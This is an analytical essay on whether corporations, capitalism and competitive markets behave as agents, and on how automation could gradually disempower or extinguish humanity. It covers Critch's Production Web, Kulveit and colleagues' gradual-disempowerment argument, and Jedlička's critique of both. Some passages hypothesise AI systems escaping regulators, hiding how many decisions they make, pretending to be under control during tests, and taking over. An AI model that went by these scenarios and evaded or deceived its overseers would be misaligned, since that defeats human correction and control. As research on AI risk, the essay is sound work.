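Another objection to the Rule of Agency is that it attributes a purpose to any system that happens to persist. A hurricane consumes energy through the organised motion of its parts, so it seems to count as a system and therefore to have the purpose of surviving. Yet it weakens over land and does nothing to stay over warm water. Most of the systems around us are ones that last, but we do not need a purpose to explain this, because the others have disappeared.

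The historian of science Jürgen Renn comes close to this objection in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*. He agrees that the technosphere organises itself, and that its structures tend to persist while people and machines come and go. But the structures can also change gradually or break down, so self-organisation does not guarantee survival. Renn warns against ascribing agency to a larger, almost divine power, such as Fate or Nature, which people feel they can rely on even when it demands sacrifices. He uses his own term, the ergosphere, from the Greek for work, to emphasise human labour and leave more room for politics to shape what happens.

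Haff can answer that having a purpose does not guarantee achieving it, since animals try to survive and still die, and that he never claimed the technosphere has foresight. This answer defends his Rule of Agency but leaves it with little predictive power. An animal whose usual food runs out looks for something else to eat, while a hurricane over land fades. The rule applies to both, so we cannot use it to predict which of them the technosphere would resemble if its present way of surviving stopped working.

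### Corporations as intelligent agents

A corporation is a smaller system with clearer boundaries, because a legal charter creates it. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are artificial intelligent agents and that people have long lived among them. He uses the definition from a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot may use cameras and motors, and a computer program receives keystrokes and writes files.

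A corporation takes in information through sales figures, customer complaints and market surveys, and acts through payments, advertisements and its employees' work. Kuipers does not list these sensors and actuators, but does list legal powers through which a corporation also acts, such as owning property, signing contracts and suing.

He adds that an intelligent agent must have knowledge and draw inferences from it. Some of a corporation's knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in its members' minds and skills, including their sense of how the company does things. A corporation draws some inferences through fixed business processes. In other cases, one person makes a decision, and colleagues check it against the company's goals and values before the company acts.

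A for-profit company's usual goal is to increase shareholder value, and its board of directors oversees progress towards it. Kuipers takes this to mean increasing the assets, and therefore the power, of the corporation itself. Shareholders selling in large numbers would endanger the corporation's existence, so it needs to persuade them to stay invested. He also argues that competition gives corporations a drive to survive, because those that fail to accumulate and protect wealth tend to disappear.

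Even a thermostat appears to meet the textbook definition of an agent, but corporations also do well on a stricter test. They choose actions because of the outcomes, as the price-setting firm described by Kenton and colleagues does.

It is harder to say whether the agent is the corporation or the people who run it. Kuipers accepts that a tiny corporation is not a separate agent from its owner. For large corporations, he cites Apple's decision in 1985 to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. This shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but the agents could still have been simply the managers who prevailed over him. Kuipers agrees that one could describe the event as office politics, but he thinks the politics was also how the corporation reached its decision, much as competition between nerve signals determines which neuron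 fires. Philosophers of group agency have developed theories of when a decision belongs to the group in this way.

Corporations also vary in how strictly they require their members to pursue profit. In 2010 a Delaware court found that the directors of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value. But Kuipers cites legal scholars who argue that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can show that this serves the shareholders' long-term interests. He concludes that a company need not be purely selfish, and that people could change those that are.

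In his pessimistic scenario, humans are subjugated rather than driven extinct. He considers the risk of a robot takeover very small, and says that humans no more face extinction from corporations than chickens or dairy cows do from humans.

### Capitalism as artificial intelligence

In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Land (2014) claims that capitalism and AI are one process directed at one end, an intelligence that organises itself outside human control. He told a conference that this identity was the only question that had guided his interests for twenty years. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, traces the idea to Land's 1993 essay *Machinic Desire*, which describes the history of capitalism as an invasion.

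In his 2014 remarks, Land supports the claim mainly by comparing two bodies of thought. Researchers on complex systems kept finding order without a central controller, for instance when they joined very simple robot parts and got behaviour that no single part explained. Advocates of free markets similarly argued that societies advance best when nobody directs them. Land asked his audience whether it was useful to keep these bodies of thought separate. The comparison may show that people in both fields admire the same sort of process, but this falls far short of showing that markets and intelligent machines are the same thing.

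Land (2017) argues in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that commerce and industry under capitalism stimulate each other in a circuit of positive feedback, and that as the circuit tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself. Mankind, Land writes, is the circuit's "temporary host, not its master", and the circuit has no purpose except itself. Accelerationism, as Land presents it, holds that the way forward is further into this process, and he does not intend his account as a warning.

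This is hard to assess partly because Land counts as capital anything that can consistently speed up social history. If a government without private firms did so, it would also be capital, so no example could refute him. *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on his thesis, reads it as a strict identity, close to a tautology. A defender can therefore say that Land is explaining what capital is and needs no evidence from the economy. But we cannot learn from a definition whether any actual economy will stop needing people. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land, grants that he follows real trends in capitalism but doubts that capital is as detached from human subjects as he believes.

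The case for calling markets intelligent is stronger. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê places Land's conception of capitalism closest to the Austrian School of economics. Friedrich Hayek, a member of that school, argued that prices carry knowledge no single person has. For example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and factories use less of it, even though few of their managers have heard of the mine.

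However, this adjustment is negative feedback that brings demand back into line with supply, whereas Land identifies capital with runaway growth. Runaway growth doesn't require intelligence, since forest fires also grow this way. The response to the price of tin is therefore a better starting point for defending the intelligence of markets than runaway growth is.

### A course that outlasts its people

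One argument supports all three accounts. A large company can replace its entire staff over forty years and still sell the same kind of product for profit. Anyone who tries to change its course tends to lose influence. Kuipers observes that even a founder or chief executive keeps the job only as long as others see their actions as consistent with the company's goals. On a larger scale, a company that gives up profit may lose its investors, and a country that restrains its industries may lose them to other countries. If no particular person keeps the system on course, and people who resist lose their influence, it is natural to conclude that the system itself sets the course.

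But the same could be said of a language. English has outlived all its early speakers. Others misunderstand or correct people who depart too far from its rules, yet hardly anyone would call English an agent.

A board of directors dismisses a chief executive because it expects a successor to produce better results, whereas nobody chooses a language's speakers for the sake of its grammar. The argument is therefore most convincing for corporations, where both the replacement and the penalties involve foresight about the company's goal. It is weaker for capitalism or the technosphere, where the penalties come from millions of employers, customers and investors with their own aims. Critch describes similar pressures but declines to call the process an agent.

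### Chiang and Alexander on the likeness to companies

Some people may conclude that companies are the real danger because they so closely resemble the AI in the extinction argument. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this plausible because technology companies already behave this way, trying to grow exponentially and eliminate their competitors.

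Chiang says that the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea, and that corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have it, but he says capitalism does not reward them for using it and presses them to let the market decide what is good. He accepts that the fears of superintelligent AI are sincere, but he thinks they reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. He is far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

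In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agrees that corporations and future superintelligences both optimise for a target that leaves out much of what people value. The people at Facebook know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

Alexander objects to Chiang's inference from the likeness. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion power. He also rejects the psychological explanation, because the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom in Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took an interest. Even if the theory had come from Silicon Valley, that would not refute it, just as misconduct in Hollywood does not affect whether celebrities are right about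 global warming.

Several readers defended Chiang in the comments on Alexander's post. They said his subject was capitalism, and that claiming capitalism is dangerous in the way people fear AI will be gives no reason to think AI is safe. This defends much of the essay, but Chiang also suggests that the fears about AI may not reflect a real threat. His most direct reason is that superintelligence is such a vague notion that it could equally be a kindly genie or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems. Instrumental convergence is a reply to this point, as Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates pi illustrates.

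Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that companies fall short of superintelligence, which Alexander's post does not try to show. It compares companies with an AI that maximises paperclips. Companies far surpass individuals at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner, but at other tasks they may do little better than their best member. For example, if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go against the world champion in 2010, it would probably not have played much better than its strongest player. A company also cannot think faster than its staff or do much to improve how their minds work.

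The interests of the people inside a company also limit what it will do. If a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all the benefits. Arbital notes that even the staff of tobacco companies might object to being killed in pursuit of their company's goals.

### If the system no longer needed people

Most of these limits exist because companies consist of people. Kuipers briefly imagines a corporation with no human workers or shareholders. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, which he describes as inspired by Land, extends the idea to the whole economy. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program, and each change makes it more profitable. Then an automated investment fund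 buys it, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, instead of cars in which parents drive their children to football.

Such an economy could grow without serving anyone. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade forever and cover the universe with steel and robots.

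But he also gives a reason to doubt this. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to companies that sold to people, and people supplied the original investment. A closed loop would therefore have to arise by accident. This could happen through gradual drift along a chain of suppliers, where each company serves the next slightly imperfectly. As an invented example, if each of a hundred companies kept 99% of the purpose passed along the chain, about 37% would be left at the end.

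Alexander speculates that a company with superhuman intelligence and the goal of maximising shareholder value might destroy humanity to make money, if other automated companies could replace humans as investors. However, he expects superintelligence to appear before anyone could build an economy around it. In this scenario, an AI with a badly specified goal causes the extinction, so objections to the argument that such an AI would do so also apply here. The surrounding economy helps explain why people might build the AI and why it might not need them afterwards.

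As long as the technosphere depends on human work, Haff's original rule of provision is a reason to expect most people to survive. Haff's later version makes that protection depend on their usefulness. If machines could run the mines, power stations and laboratories, the rule would require the technosphere to provide for the machines but no longer for people. Automation would also prevent the collapse that Haff fears, because the system could keep running when people could not keep up.

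This goes beyond what Haff claims, because he treats people as indispensable parts. It also would not amount to extinction by itself. People whom the technosphere no longer supported might still grow their own food, unless its rising use of land, water and energy left them nowhere to do it. The Rule of Agency gives the system a purpose without specifying how much land that purpose would take.

The other two accounts have the same gap. Chickens are safe from extinction because people want to eat them, so Kuipers's comparison of humans to chickens is reassuring only while corporations need human workers or customers. Land's phrase "temporary host" implies that capitalism will one day stop needing humanity, but he does not explain what would happen to the people who remained.

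## The view that a process can cause extinction without being an agent

Land leaves open what would happen to people in an economy that no longer needed them. In March 2021, Critch offered an answer in several stories that end in human extinction. He attributes the outcome to a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out its steps.

### A walk to a restaurant

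*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* introduces the idea with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people in front choose the route and the rest follow, but who is in front may change several times on the way. The process is "agent-agnostic" because the group needs someone to lead, but it hardly matters who. The commenter tkgilbert, apparently Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch thanks for his input, explains the term through roles. He suggests that asking whether a market has monopolies or unions may help more in understanding its failure than asking what a particular firm will do.

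If you want to keep one of the walkers from going to the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade that one person to leave the group. Critch suspects that some processes that could lead to extinction are similar, and that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company might be harder than changing the structure in which all the companies operate.

The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, which is an important difference from the companies in his stories. Nobody in the stories wants extinction, so something other than a shared intention has to keep the process moving toward it.

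### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies turn it into an assistant for managers, which analyses a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct staff and even settle disputes without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies automate even the chief executive's job.

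The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Together they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and a new kind of robotic manufacturing that can build almost anything, and they can now operate without input from any other company. Critch calls this network the Production Web. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, the human workers at most of these companies have left with generous retirement packages, and machines have replaced them.

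People benefit at first, because goods become plentiful and cheap. This also makes the companies hard to restrain, since the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and they are not. The companies switch from bank money to faster digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot get past the companies' defences. The companies no longer have to keep anyone content, and they keep producing until the farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

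Critch tells the story in four versions.

| Version | What happens differently |
|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first and engineers later. |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first and managers later. |
| 1c | Some banks automate to keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter ones relax theirs or lose importance. |
| 1d | Automated trading organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. Early in the second year, they begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. |

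In every version, automation increases, human control shrinks and people eventually die out. Competitive pressure to produce drives each of these changes, whoever makes them.

Critch wrote all four versions, so their agreement is not evidence that a real economy would behave this way. One reader, who asks everyone they mentor to study Critch's post, still objects that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company that replaces its staff.

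### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch reasons that a robust process probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that counteracts departures from its course. In the Production Web, competitive pressure is the control loop. A company that brings back human managers becomes slower and loses business to its rivals, so the economy as a whole returns to its earlier trend. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will eventually do both the management and the engineering, without knowing which they will take over first.

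Critch thinks that calling such processes agents would cause more confusion than it is worth. He wants researchers to look for control loops that lie outside the usual cast of companies, governments and machines. For anyone who does want to treat the processes as agents, he suggests an informal definition. An agent is a robust agent-agnostic process running on other agents, its hosts, if it meets two conditions:

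- Its Cartesian boundary, the line between an agent and its environment, cuts across the boundaries of the hosts.
- It tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with the part of it that runs on one host.

A price-fixing ring might be an example. It consists of a few sales managers from each of several companies, so it includes only part of each company. If one company dismisses those managers, the ring may carry on with the rest.

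This definition cannot settle whether competitive pressure is an agent, because it only specifies when something that is already an agent is also the kind of process Critch describes. Without the word "agent", its second condition resembles Flint's definition of an optimising system, which also stays on course despite disturbances.

### Selection without a planner

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which Critch counts among the forerunners of his idea, asks who keeps a system going when everyone hates it. Alexander answers "Moloch", the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. The answer is rhetorical, because no particular agent is responsible.

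A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that firms whose staff review every decision their software makes produce 90% of an industry's output and grow by 5% a year, while firms without any review produce the other 10% and grow by 10% a year. The firms without review produce half of the output after about 47 years and 92% after a century. No firm changed its policy and nobody chose this result, although an observer might think that somebody was steering the industry away from human control.

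Alexander's "ascended economy", in which automated companies trade in a closed loop, could arise in the same way. Critch notes that Turchin and Denkenberger's classification of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe describes this economy as non-agentic and "created by market forces". In his own concept, Critch adds that the steps towards such an economy do not depend on who takes them.

Selection among real companies may be weaker than in the calculation. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that companies vary and the market selects among them, but they cannot copy themselves. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. If companies could copy themselves, the descendants of one superb company would have taken over every industry by now. Bankruptcy also provides little information, because it is a single result of what may have been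 billions of decisions. The essay concludes that detailed planning has to happen inside companies, where people can look ahead, while selection is a slow but reliable check on their plans.

Automation could remove this limit. The same essay observes that programmers can copy the best software indefinitely without loss of performance. If a company consisted almost entirely of software, its owners might be able to copy the company too, and selection would then affect companies much more strongly.

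In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would also act on AI systems. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument to criticise it. The argument relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. Hendrycks expects AI systems in a competitive market to meet all three. He concludes that the most selfish and domineering AIs will spread, because natural selection usually favours selfish creatures.

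Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet these minimal conditions, but argue that evolution can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree. Developers borrow ideas from one another, so the lines of descent become tangled. They also redesign systems in large leaps, with some idea of what each change will do. This makes the process more like domestication. A breeder who lets only the gentlest dogs have puppies gets gentle dogs, however fiercely the dogs compete. Customers could likewise select AIs for obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree, however, that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

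Domestication is a good reply to Hendrycks but a weaker one to Critch. None of the machines in the Production Web has to be selfish, since a perfectly obedient program would also help its company outpace the others. Selection with foresight also serves the people doing the selecting. Breeders have produced chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking, because customers wanted cheap meat.

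### When institutions no longer need people

Critch concentrates on production. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, extends the argument to culture and the state.

People steer these large systems on purpose by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on human work and thought may do even more to keep them serving people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People spend their wages, and what they buy determines much of what companies produce. If machines did the work, most people would lose both their wages and this influence.

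States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future automated state to today's "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxes and can pay elites and the army to stay loyal, and their citizens take less part in politics. This is some of the best real evidence for the argument, because it shows what can happen when a state needs its citizens less. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so good institutions can survive for decades after a state starts to get money from other sources. Automation might test them more severely, because even an oil state needs human police.

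Culture has depended on people to carry it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could create and pass on ideas without people, a ruinous ideology might outlast those it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example of an idea that machines reproduce easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But people did most of the spreading, so the case illustrates only the beginning of a machine-run culture.

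One might hope that these systems would correct one another, for example through a government that protected people from the economy. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- Influence between systems can also be harmful. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking.
- Using one system to repair another can shift the burden. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food. But they would now depend on the government for money, while it no longer depended on them for taxes.
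- All three systems face similar incentives. Companies automate to make a profit, governments automate to keep up with rival states, and individuals may prefer an endlessly patient AI companion to other people.

Even if no AI sought power, a large company could use its growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion, get weaker rules on automation, and grow richer still.

One commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* objects that people sometimes consider the consequences and act against their local incentives. Governments did this in 1987, for instance, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies were making money from them. But substitutes were available at a tolerable cost, and giving up the advantages of AI might be a far greater sacrifice. Jedlička makes the broader sociological criticism that such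 scenarios leave out people's resistance.

### Where would the resources go?

Several people who replied to Critch thought that his stories concealed an ordinary fault in the individual machines. If each company's AI were aligned with the owners, meaning that it tried to do what they wanted, it would still automate, trade and produce as fast as its rivals. Competition explains why the company produces so much, but it does not determine how the proceeds are used. An aligned AI would use them for the owners, who need oxygen to live. If oxygen were running short, the AI should work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for the factories. The critics asked Critch to identify the decision at which resources start going somewhere the owners don't want.

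Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a board could give it up in small steps. At first, the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to consult it less often, even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree, and competition law may make agreement harder. Critch also pointed out that small losses compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

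The critics replied that a machine that keeps its board content while leading the board towards death is a standard example of misalignment, so the obvious remedy is to fix the machine. They also doubted that caring for people would cost enough to decide the competition. One of them imagined an economy in which the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and a more generous one reinvests 95%. The critic estimated that the generous saver's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is simply proportional to the rate of reinvestment, the loss is smaller, about a third. Another critic added that governments have regulated companies, and even invaded countries, for reasons much less serious than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time.

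Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when a faction that cared only about efficiency might gain influence too gradually to alarm anyone, and rival countries might then copy it. He gave at least a 10% probability to extinction this century through a race of this kind, compared with about 3% for a world takeover by a single system. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which he put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control to AI at 50%. These figures are his personal judgements rather than the output of a model, so the increase gives other people little reason to change their own views.

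Other answers question whether owning a company would protect people. One reader pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the air its shareholders breathe. The company would then be using its resources to raise the share price, as its managers are supposed to do. Kulveit and colleagues also cite two arguments that ownership might not last. Millidge (2025) observes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite a strong starting position. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) suggest that people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

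The aristocrats lost influence but did not die out, so their example supports a forecast of relative disempowerment much better than one of extinction. The critics' question is harder to answer for extinction. If even a few owners kept control of their automated companies, they would presumably insist on keeping some farmland and breathable air. Because everyone shares one atmosphere, protecting the owners' air would protect everyone else's too, but people who own no shares would have less assurance of land and food.

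### Rebounding and anticipating

A competitive process and a power-seeking machine would both be hard to stop, but for different reasons. Suppose a government bans fully automated companies. Business moves abroad, the country falls behind, and after some years the government relaxes the ban, much as in version 1c of the Production Web. The process then continues as before. A machine that could plan might foresee the ban and act before anyone proposed it, for instance by hiding how many decisions it was already making.

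Whether a process is an agent affects how much people can learn about controlling it by trial and error. A government can announce a policy, see what it does to the labour market, and adjust it. The labour market as a whole has no strategy for escaping a stricter policy later, but an AI with what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness might pretend to be under control during a test for that purpose. Its good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence that it is under control.

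The distinction is less clear when the process consists of agents. Companies lobby against laws long before parliaments vote on them. In version 1d, the automated organisations select news stories that make them look good and give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. Reformers could therefore meet well-prepared resistance even though nobody is planning for the process as a whole.

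But each company is protecting itself, not the competitive process. The boards in Critch's account would all like their rivals to slow down, and many might welcome a law that bound everyone equally. People who want to change such a process can therefore find allies inside it, which they could not do if it were a single agent with a single goal.

Trial and error also takes time, and a process may move too fast for it. Critch describes a "flash war" between two countries that each monitor the other's weapons and threaten total retaliation for any attack. One country's detection system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. This can happen without either detection system planning anything.

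### Changing the parts or changing the competition

The flash war shows how the remedies differ. Engineers could improve one of the parts by making the detection systems more reliable. A government could also leave the decision to retaliate to human officials, but in Critch's second version of the story, the officials receive the same false alarm and follow their instructions, and the war still kills everyone. Diplomats could instead reduce the countries' reliance on threats, making a false alarm less likely to start a war.

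In the invented industry, the careless firms took about 47 years to produce half of the output. If a campaign persuaded most of them to adopt human review before the growth began, cutting their initial share from 10% to 1%, the remaining careless firms would need about 99 years. A tenfold reduction in careless firms would therefore only roughly double the time. If a tax or subsidy instead cut their growth advantage from five percentage points to half a point, they would need about 480 years, starting from the original 10% share.

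This calculation favours changing the competition, but it leaves out that real governments could notice the trend and act, and that careful firms could find other ways to catch up. Work on the machines themselves can also reduce the competitive pressure. If engineers made human review almost effortless, for example by building AI systems that explained their decisions clearly, careful firms would grow nearly as fast as careless ones. Some of Critch's critics add that well-aligned AIs could negotiate the agreements that the boards fail to reach, which is a reason to align the machines first. That plan would work only if the machines became trustworthy before competition led their owners to stop supervising them.

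Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures of both kinds. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue and use the money to support human work. Developers could build AI delegates that represent people's interests and keep pace with the automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because companies will try harder to evade the rules as the forbidden uses become more valuable. A country that restricted AI on its own might also lose influence to countries that did not. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

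A control loop could also benefit people. Critch endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield (2019) for market-like competition among providers of regulation, which might help the rules keep pace with the technology. He sees this as a robust agent-agnostic process that would protect society. But he leaves open how much competitive pressure an industry can safely tolerate, and what would convince its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

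## The view that people and institutions remain the agents

The competitive pressure that drives Critch's stories consists of other people's decisions. When a board tells its automated chief executive to consult it less often, the board is responding to rival boards that did the same, investors who might sell, and a parliament that left the practice legal. Each of these people could have decided differently. On the fourth view, anyone who says that technology or the market wants something has mistaken the combined result of many human choices for a separate will.

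Jedlička points out that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, or track widths, before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory did much to decide which one prevailed. Someone who noticed only that American railways share one gauge might suppose that engineers simply discovered the best one. In Britain, Parliament settled a similar dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846.

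The example also shows where the argument is weaker. Politics and war helped determine the width, but railways that wanted to exchange trains had a strong reason to agree on a common width, whoever won. Critch could similarly argue that people may decide which jobs machines take over first but still have little say over whether machines take over most of them.

### Technological determinism and its rival

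Technological determinism is the idea that technology drives social change. In its strong form, which Jedlička takes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, technology develops by its own internal logic and determines how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technology's momentum carries more weight. In both forms, technology develops more or less autonomously and has an overpowering effect on people. Jedlička traces this idea to the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1977 work.

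Land's account of capitalism, in which humanity is only a temporary host, is close to the strong form. Critch's is harder to classify, because competition between companies drives the process he describes and technology only makes it possible. Jedlička calls gradual disempowerment determinist mainly because its proponents build their scenarios by extending current trends in AI and then working out the effects on society, as if society would have little influence on those trends.

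He thinks determinists are partly right, because physical limits, such as the energy that AI systems need, will constrain the future whatever people want.

The rival account is that people and technology shape each other, an idea scholars call co-production. Jedlička's main example is weapons. New weapons transformed war between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, but governments also transformed research. After the Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb, governments and private firms put large sums into sciences with military potential, which led to more weapons.

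Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People therefore choose twice, when they invent something and when they use it. However, a general whose enemy already has machine guns still makes a decision but is hardly free to do without them, because the alternative may be defeat. The image is most helpful when everyone who could use a technology can agree not to.

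### Scenarios without resistance

Jedlička criticises two accounts of gradual catastrophe in detail. One is Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the loss of human influence. The other is a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses irreversibly. These harms include manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

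Jedlička mainly objects that both accounts consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In the labour-market loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, workers who expect machines to replace them train less. They might instead go on strike, as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they demanded rules on the use of AI. If the workers won, employers would automate more slowly. Jedlička argues that it would be historically unusual for a society to slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

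The scenarios can fairly be criticised for how little attention they give to conflict, but this does less to weaken the argument behind them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes and voting, and they expect both to lose their force as machines replace people. A strike does not stop production if the workers are not needed. As Jedlička notes, they also assume that security forces strengthened by AI could hold back a revolution. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance is most likely to succeed while companies and armies still need people, and Jedlička observes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers.

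He describes several social mechanisms that could redirect the spread of AI. They do not all slow it down.

| Mechanism | How it could slow AI | How it could speed AI up |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The public blames AI for job losses, whether or not AI caused them. | People treat advanced AI as inevitable and stop objecting. |
| Mobilisation | Displaced workers form movements against AI. | People whose income depends on AI companies organise to defend them. |
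| Lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse | Early safety rules become standard practice. | Institutions come to depend on AI and cannot easily give it up. |
| Differences between countries | Strong labour protection in the European Union softens the disruption. | The United States and China race each other. |
| Personal relationships with AI | People who feel that AI limits their freedom push back, a response psychologists call reactance. | People become attached to AI companions and speak up for them. |

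Differences between countries particularly weaken the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently. But a country that kept people in charge would have to withstand pressure from countries that did not.

Jedlička combines these mechanisms in what he calls a social singularity. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, often the point at which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence. A social singularity happens when the expectation of that threshold leads people to redirect AI development. It could come first and prevent the technological one. A prediction of runaway AI might therefore defeat itself by alarming people into action, whereas in a bank run the fear that a bank will fail can make it fail.

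The historical analogies support only part of this. In 1811 and 1812, the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines that threatened their livelihoods, and in the 1830s farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. They are evidence that people resist such technologies, but not that resistance succeeds. He presents his analogies as aids to thought and warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that does not guarantee that they would escape one set by machines more intelligent than people.

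The analogies are also weakest where AI differs most from earlier machines, in its potential to replace soldiers as well as workers. A power loom could replace a weaver, but stopping a weavers' revolt still required soldiers.

Even successful resistance might not be peaceful. Jedlička suggests that the printing press contributed to conflicts such as the Thirty Years' War by spreading the ideas of the Reformation. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public thought. He does not estimate how likely any of these paths is. His paper gives good reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but little reason to expect that a rougher one would end well.

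### When people supply the planning

The fourth view also applies to the argument about a single dangerous machine. Carlsmith's version requires advanced ability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, but people, rather than the machine, could supply the planning and awareness.

Suppose an AI is superb at running factories but has no understanding of what power over people would achieve. Left alone, it would make paperclips and never attempt a takeover. An ambitious owner could still use it to dominate an industry and then a government. The owner would choose the targets, decide when to act and hide the operation from regulators, while the machine carried out each step better than any human staff could.

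Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a precedent. The worm was sophisticated and destructive, but people had planned the attack, gathered the intelligence and selected the target. If such tools became far more capable, they might cause a catastrophe without any machine being able to plan.

This argument supports a forecast of tyranny better than one of extinction, because an owner who wants power also wants to stay alive. To cause extinction, the owner would have to want everyone dead or make an enormous mistake. Few people want everyone dead, but if the technology were widely available, a few might be enough to cause extinction.

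One could object, and may well be right, that the owner and the machine together have all of Carlsmith's properties, so the combination is itself a dangerous agent. Similarly, a bank robber and a getaway driver make up a gang with a plan. But the police would still want to know who made the plan, because arresting that person might end the robberies.

The owner of a machine is subject to laws and can go to prison. The owner must also communicate with the machine, which leaves traces for investigators, and can direct only a limited number of machines. These weaknesses disappear as the machine takes over the planning.

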